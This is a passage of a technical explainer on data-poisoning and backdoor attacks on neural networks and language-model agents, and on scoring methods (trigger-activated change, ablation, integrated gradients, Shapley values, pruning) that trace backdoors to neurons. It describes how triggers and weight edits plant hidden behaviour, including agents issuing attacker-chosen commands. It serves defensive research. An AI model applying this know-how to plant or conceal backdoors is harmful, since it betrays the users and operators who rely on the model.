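# Tracing a poisoning attack to the neurons it altered, and how far such findings can be trusted

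## Poisoning attacks, neurons and attribution

A poisoning attack corrupts a machine-learning model through its training data or its weights, so that the model makes errors the attacker chose. A large neural network has billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that store what the network has learned. Attribution here means tracing those errors to particular parts of the network, such as single neurons or the attention heads of a language model. An investigator who finds the right parts may be able to switch them off and keep the rest of the model.

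Many organisations take models from vendors or public repositories and never see the training data, so often they can examine only the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes an attacker who downloads a public model, trains a hidden behaviour into it and uploads it again under a similar name. For that reason, the programme concentrated on inspecting finished models.

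### Three ways to compromise a model

Label flipping is the simplest kind of poisoning attack. Suppose a company trains a classifier on photographs of traffic signs, and an attacker relabels some of the stop signs as speed-limit signs without changing the photographs. Training on those labels shifts the boundary between the two classes, so the finished model misreads some ordinary stop signs. The attacker doesn't have to do anything more after training. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such attacks, also lists a method called FLIP that plants a backdoor by changing only labels, so label flipping and backdoor attacks overlap.

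A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present in the input. The trigger can be a pattern, a word or some other condition. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard recipe in *BadNets*. They pasted a small yellow square onto copies of the stop signs in a share of the training images, labelled those copies "speed limit" and trained the network in the usual way. "Speed limit" is the target class, the label the attacker wants. For some of their test models, Reese and colleagues also pasted the trigger onto other kinds of sign but kept the correct labels, so that the trigger worked on only one class.

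An attacker with access to the finished model can change its weights directly, without touching the training data. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, a method that rewrites chosen weight matrices inside a language model using only 15 clean examples and a poisoned counterpart of each. On two models, of 1.5 and 6 billion parameters (the weights and other numbers set in training), the edit often made the backdoor almost completely reliable, with a negligible loss on ordinary tasks. An attacker could also tamper with the architecture, meaning how the network's parts are connected, but a buyer can compare that with the published design, and the TrojAI programme did not cover such attacks.

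### Why a poisoned model passes ordinary tests

Backdoored models are evaluated on clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. ASR is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. The table gives invented results for a classifier with a yellow-square backdoor.

| Test images | Classified as stop | Classified as speed limit |
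|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary stop signs | 96 | 4 |
| 100 ordinary speed-limit signs | 5 | 95 |
| 100 stop signs with the yellow square | 7 | 93 |

The first two rows give a clean accuracy of 95.5% (191 correct out of 200), and the last row gives an ASR of 93%. A buyer doesn't know about the yellow square, so their test set contains only images like those in the first two rows. Even if one test image in a thousand had the square, measured accuracy would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

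The real figures in *BadNets* are similar. A clean sign detector averaged 90.0% accuracy on clean images and the backdoored one 89.3%, but the backdoored one classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. Some apparent attack success is unrelated to the poisoning, because a sticker also covers part of the sign. In a related test, the yellow square alone cut the clean detector's average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. An attack success rate (ASR) is therefore most informative when reported alongside the same measurement for a clean model.

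Label flipping causes errors on ordinary inputs, so a good test set can reveal them if the tester checks each class separately. However, a small drop in accuracy on one class is hard to distinguish from random variation between training runs.

### How little poison an attack needs

Researchers long assumed that to poison a language model, an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of its training text, which for a large model would be an enormous amount. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, the amount of training text was proportional to model size, so the largest model was trained on over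 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

One hundred such documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, although they made up only 0.0035% of the training tokens (words or fragments of words) for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. So the number of documents mattered much more than their share of the training data. However, gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, and Anthropic says in its account of the work that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, with a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, further training on clean text slowly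 weakened the effect.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor for a harder behaviour survives later training. They poisoned only the initial training text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent issue a command of the attacker's choosing. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest model issued the command on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. These rates are generous because a prompt counted as a success if any one of 32 attempts produced the command. In a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts.

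By a rough calculation, those 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, and the 250 in the earlier study about 420,000. Similar amounts of poison produced reliable gibberish in one experiment and a barely measurable effect in the other. The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but the number of documents needed is clearly not always 250. Both amounts are small enough that a filter would have to catch nearly all the poison, and ordinary benchmarks don't reveal it. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a set of general tests after initial training, against 58.3% for the clean one.

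### Neurons, channels and attention heads

A component is any part of a network that an investigator can score. The smallest one in common use is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function:

$$a = \phi(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The output $a$ is the neuron's activation. A common choice for $\phi$ replaces negative sums with zero. Language models use the same arithmetic. *NeuroAda* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), counts each row of a weight matrix as one neuron.

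Many neurons in an image network share their weights. A convolutional channel applies one small grid of weights, the filter, at every position in the image and outputs a map of where the image matches the filter. In the *BadNets* digit classifier, for example, each first-layer channel has a filter of 5 by 5 weights and produces a map of 24 by 24 activations, so 576 neurons use the same 25 weights. Because of this sharing, investigators of image models usually score whole channels.

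An attention head moves information between positions in a text. From the current representation of each token, the head computes three lists of numbers: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the comparisons into positive shares that sum to one, and outputs the average of the values weighted by those shares:

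$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query. A head that gives a large share of its attention to a trigger word can carry information about that word to the position where the model produces its answer.

An attribution score measures how much a component contributes to a given output. Many formulas exist, and some only estimate this contribution, so investigators check the scores by intervening in the network. In ablation, they set a component's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and run the model again. Suppose zeroing one channel in the invented sign classifier cut the errors in the last row from 93 to 10 and left the first two rows unchanged. The attack evidently depended on that channel. A "backdoor neuron" usually means a neuron whose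 removal sharply lowers the ASR in this way, whether or not the attack changed its weights.

Activation patching replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another. The investigator runs the model on a plain stop sign and on the same sign with the yellow square, then copies the channel's output from the second run into the first. If the model now classifies the plain sign as "speed limit", that output is enough to produce the error. Copying the channel's output from the first run into the second tests whether the error depends on it. An advantage of patching is that it inserts values the network actually produced, whereas setting the output to zero may give later layers an input that never occurs in normal use. Patching requires an example of the trigger, or a good guess at one.

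### The trigger neurons in BadNets

The idea that a backdoor might sit in identifiable neurons dates from the first backdoor experiments. Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters in their digit classifier that matched the trigger. They found no such filters in their traffic-sign network, partly, they thought, because the signs appeared at many sizes and angles. So they averaged the activations of its last convolutional layer over clean images and over images with the trigger, and took the difference. Three groups of neurons stood out, which they described as active if and only if the trigger was present.

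They then retrained the network on clean data to recognise Swedish signs, leaving the convolutional layers unchanged. The same neurons still fired. Accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network that was never poisoned.

A difference in average activity shows only that the neurons' activity is correlated with the trigger. Gu and colleagues got closer to a causal test when they tried to strengthen the attack. They multiplied the weights feeding the three groups by 20 before the Swedish retraining, and accuracy on triggered signs dropped to 45.1%, or to 30.8% with a factor of 100. But accuracy on clean signs fell as well, to 68.3% and then 59.4%. The strengthened neurons must therefore have been active on clean signs too, so "if and only if" was probably too strong a description.

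### Three separate questions

An investigation of a suspect model can ask:

1. Was the model compromised?
2. Which components carry the bad behaviour?
3. Which weights did the attack change?

Gu and colleagues knew their network was poisoned because they had poisoned it themselves. Their activation maps give some evidence of which components carry the trigger behaviour, but they don't establish which weights the poisoned training changed. Finding a component that carries trigger-like behaviour also doesn't prove an attack, since models trained on clean data can have such behaviour too (a natural backdoor).

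A small invented circuit shows how the last two questions can have different answers. Neuron A is in an early layer and neuron B is in a later one. B computes $\max(0, 3A - 1)$ and adds $2B$ to the score for "speed limit". In the unpoisoned network, A does not respond to yellow squares, so both neurons output 0. The attacker changes a single weight into A so that A outputs 1 whenever the square is present. B then outputs 2, which raises the "speed limit" score by 4. Setting B to zero stops the attack, so B is a backdoor neuron. But the attacker changed no weights into or out of B, so comparing the two networks' weights would identify only A.

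Individual weight changes can also be too small to stand out. If a neuron has 4,096 inputs, each equal to 1 when the trigger is present, and training raises every weight by 0.001, the neuron's sum rises by about 4.1. Real inputs are less uniform, but standard gradient training moves each weight in whichever direction reduces the error on the training examples, so many tiny changes can still add up to a large effect.

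How many weights change depends on the kind of training. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after each training stage, counting a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards or preferences, left 68.5% to 96% unchanged, and the weights that changed were spread over nearly every matrix in the network. A list of changed weights is therefore likely to be very long, or at least very scattered.

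Most entries on such a list may not matter much either. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) cites an experiment in which Yu and colleagues undid a random selection of up to 99% of the changes from fine-tuning, with little effect on performance. These studies measured ordinary training, so they apply to backdoors only by analogy. Still, poisoned fine-tuning uses the same procedure, and it mixes the changes that plant the backdoor with those that teach the intended task.

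Identifying which weights an attack changed also requires an earlier clean version of the model for comparison. A directly edited model has one, and so does a fine-tuned model whose original is public. Reese and colleagues found detection much easier when they could subtract the original and look for oddities in the difference. A model trained from scratch on poisoned data has no earlier clean version. The nearest substitute is a reference model, one known or assumed to be clean, but two networks trained from different random starts will differ in nearly all their weights even if neither is poisoned.

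## Scoring neurons when examples of the attack are available

Sometimes an investigator has seen the attack happen. A car's logs may contain images of stop signs that its classifier misread, or someone may have found the yellow sticker. Anyone who knows the trigger can add it to clean images and compare the network's activations on each image with and without it. The two versions differ only in the trigger, so any difference in activations must come from it.

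Investigators with examples of the attack score neurons in four main ways. They can measure how much a neuron's activation changes, measure the effect of removing the neuron, use its gradient to predict that effect, or compute its Shapley value, which averages the effect over many combinations of other removed neurons. These scores often disagree, and a small invented example shows why.

### Three networks with the same backdoor

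Suppose a traffic-sign classifier computes a single number $s$ and answers "speed limit", the target class, whenever $s$ is positive. An ordinary stop sign gives $s=-1$. A yellow square on the sign switches one or two hidden units from 0 to 1, and the score becomes

$$s = -1 + \sum_k w_k a_k$$

where $a_k$ is the activation of unit $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight from that unit to the output.

One version of the network has a single trigger unit with a weight of 6. The yellow square raises $s$ to 5, and removing the unit brings $s$ back to −1.

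In another version, two redundant units each have a weight of 6. The square raises $s$ to 11. Removing either unit leaves $s$ at 5, so the network still outputs "speed limit".

The last version has a joint pair, two units with a weight of 0.8 each. Together they raise $s$ to 0.6, which changes the answer. Removing either one lowers $s$ to −0.2 and restores the right answer. Switching on only one of them on an ordinary stop sign also gives −0.2, so the answer stays right.

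All three networks have an attack success rate of 100%, but each needs a different repair.

### Trigger-activated change

The simplest score is trigger-activated change (TAC), which Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, defined for the channels of an image network:

$$\mathrm{TAC}_k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \lVert F_k(x) - F_k(T(x)) \rVert_2$$

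Here $D$ is a set of test images, $T(x)$ is the image $x$ with the trigger added, and $F_k$ is the map of activations that channel $k$ outputs. The double bars denote the distance between the maps for $x$ and $T(x)$. For a single neuron, this is the absolute difference between its two activations. Two runs of the network per image are enough to score every channel. Zheng and colleagues found that, in some layers of a classifier with a BadNets backdoor, a few channels scored far higher than the rest.

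Subtracting the clean activation is important because some normal neurons fire strongly on almost any input. *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing* (2023) gives this as a reason not to locate poisoned neurons by raw activation, and adds that the problem gets worse with few samples.

In the invented networks, every trigger unit has a TAC of 1. A unit that responded to the yellow square in the same way but had an outgoing weight of 0 would also have a TAC of 1, even though it couldn't affect the answer. TAC also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If $\phi$ replaces negative sums with zero, as it commonly does, doubling the weights and bias that feed a neuron and halving its outgoing weights doubles its TAC without changing the network's answers. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) treats TAC as an "oracle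 metric" of each neuron's contribution to the attack. TAC is an oracle in that computing it requires the trigger, which defenders usually lack. But it measures a neuron's response to the trigger, which may differ a lot from the neuron's contribution to the attack.

Measured TAC values track the strength of an attack only loosely. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten attacks on image classifiers. Two of the BadNets models had an attack success rate of 100% on the same dataset, but TAC was 3.90 in the model trained with 5% poisoned images and 8.03 in the one trained with 0.3%.

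Tajalli and colleagues proposed two corrections. They divide a channel's TAC by the TAC of the same channel in a clean reference model, so that a large, conspicuous trigger doesn't inflate the score. This assumes that channels with the same index do the same job in both networks, which separate training runs don't guarantee. They also multiply the ratio by a number computed from the weights, which they interpret as the channel's influence on later layers. But as Zheng and colleagues define it, that number is an upper bound on how strongly the channel can respond to the image. It doesn't involve the weights from the channel to the output, so a channel that responds to the trigger but has no effect on the output could still score highly.

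The distance in the formula also ignores direction, so a neuron that the trigger silences can score as highly as one it excites. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses a version for language models that keeps the direction. It averages the change in all of a layer's activations across prompts into one list of numbers, which researchers can use to check whether two triggers push the model the same way. But changes in opposite directions on different prompts cancel out.

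### Removing one neuron at a time

Ablation is a more direct method. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *PBP*, a study of malware classifiers, defined a neuron's sensitivity to the backdoor as

$$\zeta_k = L(f) - L(f_{-k}), \qquad L(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_f(y \mid T(x))\right]$$

where $f_{-k}$ is the model without neuron $k$, and $p_f(y \mid T(x))$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label $y$ on an input with the trigger. The loss $L$ is high when the attack works, so a large positive $\zeta_k$ means that removing the neuron helps the model recover. *NEAT* (2025) includes a similar score for ordinary language-model behaviour, the fall in the log-probability of the model's top prediction when a neuron is removed.

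In the invented networks, let the probability of "speed limit" be $1/(1+e^{-s})$, so that the loss on a stop sign with the yellow square is $\log(1+e^{s})$. Removing the single unit lowers the loss from 5.01 to 0.31, a sensitivity of 4.69. Removing one of the joint units also stops the attack, but lowers the loss only from 1.04 to 0.60, a sensitivity of 0.44. The score is highest for one of the redundant units, whose removal lowers the loss from 11.00 to 5.01, a sensitivity of 5.99, but is the only one of the three that doesn't stop the attack.

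The choice of loss causes this. Once the model is confidently wrong, the loss against the correct label keeps growing with $s$, so a reduction from 11 to 5 looks like a large improvement. Removal raises the loss against the attacker's label by 1.31 for the single unit, 0.007 for each redundant unit and 0.36 for each joint unit, so this measure matches the actual results better. Counting changed answers gives 1, 0 and 1 respectively for the same three cases.

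Scoring neurons one at a time, with any version of the score, does not show that removing both redundant units would stop the attack. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their definition ignores such joint effects and can therefore misidentify the important neurons. Testing pairs would catch this case, but a layer of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs. Even scoring the 10,000 neurons individually takes about 10 million runs of the network with 1,000 attacked inputs.

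### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient gives an estimate for all neurons at once. The gradient of $s$ with respect to a neuron's activation is the rate at which $s$ changes when that activation changes slightly. Multiplying it by the actual change in activation estimates the neuron's total effect:

$$G_k = (a_k - a'_k)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_k}$$

Here $a_k$ is the activation on the attacked input and $a'_k$ is a baseline. A natural choice of baseline is the activation on the same input without the trigger. With a baseline of zero, the formula becomes the product of gradient and activation. Computing $G_k$ takes one forward and one backward run through the network per attacked input, plus a forward run for the baseline. In the invented networks, $G_k$ is 6 for the single unit and for each redundant unit, and 0.8 for each joint unit. Unlike TAC, $G_k$ takes outgoing weights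 into account.

The estimate is exact here only because $s$ is a weighted sum. It is wrong for the two-neuron circuit from the previous section, where B computes $\max(0, 3A-1)$ and adds $2B$ to the score. When the trigger raises A from 0 to 1, the score rises by 4. The gradient at $A=1$ is 6, so gradient times activation overestimates the rise as 6. At $A=0$, neuron B is off and the gradient is 0, so the same calculation on the clean input would give 0 and miss A's effect.

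Integrated gradients correct this by averaging the gradient over the whole path from the baseline to the attacked input:

$$IG_k = (a_k - a'_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial a_k}\Big(a' + t\,(a-a')\Big)\,dt$$

For A, the gradient is 0 over the first third of the path and 6 over the rest, which averages to 4, the true effect. Researchers approximate the integral with a limited number of steps. For example, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) used 50 steps, which takes roughly 50 times as much computation as a single gradient.

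The path also matters when the investigator scores the probability of the target class instead of $s$. A probability near 1 barely changes when activations change slightly, so its gradient is close to zero when the attack is most successful. Gradient times activation then gives 0.04 for the single unit, 0.0001 for each redundant unit and 0.18 for each joint unit, so the strongest attack gets the lowest scores. Integrated gradients give 0.72, 0.37 and 0.19 for the same units, and within each network the scores add up to the total change in probability.

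In an early defence, *Poison as a Cure*, Chan and Ong (2019) used a poisoned network's gradients differently, tracing them back to the input pixels. They reasoned that a poisoned network contains neurons that fire only on the trigger and have unusually large weights. The gradient at a pixel is a sum over the active neurons connected to it, so the trigger's pixels should have large gradients on poisoned images. On clean images, the trigger neurons are off and contribute nothing. The signal was too noisy to see in individual images, but the main pattern shared across many gradients resembled the trigger. The assumption that these neurons fire only on the trigger is probably too strict, as the BadNets results suggest.

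### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are neurons and the winnings are the attack's success. For each neuron, the calculation considers every subset of the other neurons, measures how much adding the neuron to that subset increases success, and averages the results:

$$\phi_k = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[m(C \cup \{k\}) - m(C)\big]$$

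$N$ is the set of all $n$ neurons, and $m(C)$ is the attack success rate when only the neurons in $C$ are working. The fractions weight the average so that it equals the amount a neuron adds to the success rate when the neurons are switched on one by one, averaged over every possible order.

With the redundant pair, whichever unit is added first changes the answer and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/2. With the joint pair, whichever is added last changes the answer, so each also gets 1/2. The single unit gets 1. The Shapley value divides credit fairly in the redundant network, where removing either unit alone had no effect, but it can't distinguish redundant units from units that need each other. Individual tests can, because removing one unit from the full network changes the answer only for the joint pair, and switching on one unit alone changes it only for the redundant pair.

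| Score for each trigger unit | Single unit | Redundant pair | Joint pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger-activated change | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Removal: change in the answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Removal: fall in loss against the correct label | 4.69 | 5.99 | 0.44 |
| Gradient times activation, on $s$ | 6 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Gradient times activation, on probability | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, on probability | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
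| Shapley value, on the answer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the investigator chose to measure. If every method measured the units' effects on $s$ itself, removal, gradient times activation, integrated gradients and the Shapley value would all give 6, 6 and 0.8, because $s$ is a weighted sum. Their formulas give different results only when the units' effects aren't additive, as with a probability or a yes-or-no answer.

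Computing exact Shapley values is impossible for real networks, since even 20 neurons have over a million subsets. In *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation*, Guan, Tu and colleagues (2021) estimated them from random orderings of the neurons. For each ordering, they removed neurons one by one and recorded how far the attack success rate fell each time. They stopped removing neurons when the rate dropped below a threshold such as 20%, and after 30 orderings they began to favour the neurons that had scored highest so far. Fifty orderings took about 10 minutes on a traffic-sign classifier. To check these shortcuts, they compared the result with a slow estimate from 5,000 orderings, and 46 of the top 50 neurons were among the top 70 in the slow estimate.

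Stopping early changes what the score means, however, because Guan and colleagues left unmeasured neurons out of the average instead of counting them as zero. In the joint pair, removing the first unit stops the attack, so the other unit isn't measured in that order. Each unit's average then includes only the orders in which it came first, and its score is 1 instead of 1/2. The redundant pair still gets 1/2 each. This may be an advantage for repairing a model, since the estimate now separates the two kinds of pair.

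Guan and colleagues then pruned the highest-scoring neurons, about 1% of the total, and fine-tuned the model on one clean image per class. They mostly worked with a reconstructed trigger, but also tested the real one. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, pruning and fine-tuning with the real trigger cut the attack success rate from 99.57% to 0.03%, while clean accuracy fell only from 86.05% to 85.66%. The reconstructed trigger did almost as well there. The real trigger helped more with a face-recognition backdoor triggered by a pair of glasses, where clean accuracy fell from 98.39% to 97.26% with the real trigger and to 95.94% with the reconstructed one.

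### How the selected neurons behave

Two studies from 2024 used these scores to choose neurons and then examined their activations. Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier with four fully connected layers to recognise malicious Windows programs, and planted a backdoor that made it accept malware carrying the trigger. In each layer, they selected the 20% of neurons with the highest sensitivity. In the backdoored model, the trigger substantially shifted these neurons' activations on malware, and the shift grew from layer to layer. A clean model showed no substantial shift. Nguyen and colleagues present this result only in plots, and the choice of 20% is arbitrary, since every layer has a top 20% whether or not that many neurons matter.

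Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) did something similar with image classifiers in *UNIT*. They used SHAP, a widely used tool that approximates Shapley values, to find the 1% of neurons in the twelfth layer that mattered most when the model processed poisoned images. They did this for models with 11 different backdoors and for one clean model, which they tested on images with the BadNets trigger. They compared the neurons' activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned images. The two sets of activations were indistinguishable in the clean model but clearly separate in the backdoored ones, with much higher values on the poisoned images.

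The separation is informative because some of those attacks were designed to make clean and poisoned images produce similar activations across a whole layer. It is weaker evidence that the selected neurons cause the attack, because SHAP selected them for their importance on poisoned images, so it is not surprising that they respond strongly to such images.

Both studies used their observations to design defences that need only clean data. Cheng and colleagues capped each neuron's activation instead of removing the neuron, because some "hybrid" neurons process both the trigger and normal features. Across 14 attacks, this reduced the average attack success rate from 98.39% to 3.20%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.26% to 91.77%. Nguyen and colleagues retrained the model while pushing the suspected neurons in the opposite direction. Their abstract reports that attack success fell from 100%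 to almost 0%, but in their main tests on Windows programs, 15% to 18% of attacks still succeeded.

### How far the scores agree

More recent studies compare scores with one another, mostly on the ordinary behaviour of language models. Scores that use gradients differ sharply from those that use only activations or the size of weights. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.58 between integrated gradients and Wanda, a pruning score that combines the size of weights with the size of their inputs. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and −1 means exactly reversed ones. The disagreement arises partly because the gradient-type methods favoured early and middle layers, while the magnitude-based ones favoured late layers. A ranking of neurons across the whole network may therefore reflect the layers that a score favours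 more than it reflects the attack.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to prefer gradients. It compares eight scores by the coverage of the neuron groups they identify (higher is better). Combining gradients with standardised activations reached 9.04%, and gradients alone reached 6.31%. The three scores based on activations without gradients reached between 2.53% and 2.74%, slightly below a control that shuffled neurons between groups. However, those three scores measured raw activity, whereas TAC measures a difference between paired inputs, so TAC might have done better.

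Variants of the same method give more similar results, at least for the highest-scoring neurons. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of how a language model handles grammar, one version of a gradient score includes a neuron's effects through later neurons, while another leaves out most of these effects. The two versions shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. The choice between them would matter in the circuit above, where neuron A affects the output only through neuron B.

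Agreement between scoring methods doesn't show that they are right. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times activation on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They scored "features", patterns of activation extracted by a separate network, rather than individual neurons. They applied the methods to a small neural network trained to recognise the sentiment of film reviews from these features, and the three sets of scores correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. But when they changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured the effect on its output, the scores correlated with the size of the effect at 0.28 at most. Part of this gap may arise because the scores explained the small network's predictions, while the interventions measured changes in GPT-2's.

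Tajalli and colleagues compared measures on backdoored models, but they ranked attacks rather than neurons. Across 76 combinations of dataset, attack and poisoning rate, their measures of trigger response and channel sensitivity had an average correlation of 0.50 within each dataset and 0.27 when they pooled the datasets. One of the measures is partly a product of the others, which probably raises both figures. None of these studies directly compares how the four kinds of score rank the neurons behind a known backdoor, so an investigator can't assume that a different score would give a similar ranking.

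### Label flipping has no trigger to add

If the attacker used label flipping to plant a backdoor, as in the FLIP method, a trigger exists and the same scores apply. Ordinary label flipping leaves no trigger, so the investigator has no matched pairs and must compare inputs of the affected class with other inputs. For activations, the nearest substitute for TAC is

$$D_k = \mathbb{E}[a_k \mid \text{stop signs}] - \mathbb{E}[a_k \mid \text{other signs}]$$

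This comparison is much weaker. Stop signs differ from other signs in colour, shape and lettering, so $D_k$ is large for every neuron that recognises them, including those that work properly. Comparing misread stop signs with correctly read ones removes some of these differences, but the misread ones may just be darker or more blurred.

The other scores are easier to adapt. For removal, the investigator measures the loss on unaltered stop signs and checks separately that accuracy on the other classes doesn't drop. The Shapley value can use the error rate on stop signs in place of the attack success rate. Guan and colleagues' variant, which selects neurons that matter a lot for the attack and little for clean accuracy, could help here. For gradients, it makes sense to score the difference between "speed limit" and "stop" instead of "speed limit" alone. Chan and Ong's results with backdoors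 are consistent with this. In all 18 of their experiments, the poison signal was strongest when they computed the loss against the poisoned images' original class.

However, even a well-chosen contrast may fail to identify a responsible neuron. Suppose a unit outputs 1 on stop signs and 0 on other signs, and a clean network computes $s = 2 - 3a$. Stop signs score −1, so the network classifies them correctly. Training on flipped labels weakens the weight from −3 to −1.5, so stop signs now score 0.5 and the network classifies them as speed-limit signs. The activation contrast $D_k$ is 1, which draws attention to the unit. But removing the unit raises $s$ to 2 and makes the error worse, so its sensitivity is negative (−1.15). Gradient times activation is −1.5, which correctly indicates that the unit still pushes towards "stop". Its Shapley value for the error is 0, because the network misclassifies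 the sign with or without it.

The attacker changed only the weight leading out of this unit. The error occurs because the unit now contributes too little, not because it carries the bad behaviour. Xie and Al-Moubayed found a comparable difference when they edited sentences. Their methods identified the features that changed when they inserted a phrase expressing sentiment (0.792 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but did little better than chance when they deleted a sentiment word (0.520). The analogy is loose because they changed the input, whereas label flipping changes the weights. Still, a trigger typically adds something that a score can detect, while label flipping may only weaken what was already there. An investigator who has the model from before the poisoned training can run the same stop sign through both versions and see the unit's contribution shrink from −3 to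 −1.5.

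## Looking for suspicious neurons with clean data only

An investigator who has never seen the trigger can't add it to an image, and so can't compute the scores in the previous section. The investigator has only the suspect model and, usually, a small set of clean inputs, which for a traffic-sign classifier might be a few hundred photographs of ordinary signs. To rank neurons, the investigator has to assume something about how a backdoor neuron behaves when no trigger is present.

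Between 2018 and 2022, researchers tried several assumptions about how backdoor neurons differ from others. Backdoor neurons might stay silent on clean inputs, push every input towards one class when someone raises their activation, be unusually close to firing, or have had different average activations during training than on clean data. Most of the experiments used small image classifiers and the attacks of the time, so their numbers are not a guide to current performance.

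### Removing quiet neurons

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, started from the BadNets finding that some neurons respond to the trigger but hardly at all to clean inputs. They saw the same pattern in a face-recognition network and a speech network. If a neuron does nothing on clean inputs, the model can lose it without harm, which suggests a simple procedure:

1. Run clean inputs through the model and record the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer.
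2. Remove the channels one at a time, quietest first, and measure clean accuracy after each removal.
3. Stop when clean accuracy has dropped by more than a chosen amount (4% in their tests).
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

Removal alone cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for spoken digits and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. Fine-tuning alone was enough for faces, but it left 43.5% for digits and 92.1% for traffic signs. According to Liu and colleagues, this is because gradient training changes a neuron's weights only if at least one training input activates the neuron, so a neuron that is silent on clean data keeps its backdoor. Removal and fine-tuning together left 0% for faces, 2.0% for digits and 28.8% for traffic signs, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. The traffic-sign attack was harder to stop because any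 wrong answer counted as a success.

Fine-Pruning is less useful for attribution. The attack success rate collapsed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's channels had been pruned. The quietest channels responded to neither clean inputs nor the trigger, so removing them changed nothing, and the backdoor channels came later in the order. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell where the harmless channels end and the backdoor ones begin, and is left with a long list that probably includes the backdoor neurons. Liu and colleagues also built an attack that puts the backdoor on neurons that clean inputs activate too, so backdoor neurons aren't always quiet on clean data.

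### Raising one neuron at a time

An investigator can set a neuron's activation directly, without waiting for an input that activates it. In *ABS* (Artificial Brain Stimulation), Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) reasoned that a trigger that works on any image must override whatever else the image contains. If a single neuron causes this override, raising its activation should push images of every class towards the target class, even with no trigger present.

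The method needs one clean image per class. The investigator runs the model on an image $x$, holds the other neurons in the layer at their observed values, and varies the activation $v$ of neuron $k$. Let $Z_t(x)$ be the model's ordinary score for class $t$, and $Z_t(x,v)$ the score when neuron $k$ has activation $v$. The neuron's effect on class $t$ is

$$E_{k,t} = \min_{x\,\notin\,t}\Big[\max_v Z_t(x,v) - Z_t(x)\Big]$$

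where the minimum covers the images that don't belong to class $t$. The suspicion score is the neuron's largest effect on any class minus its second-largest.

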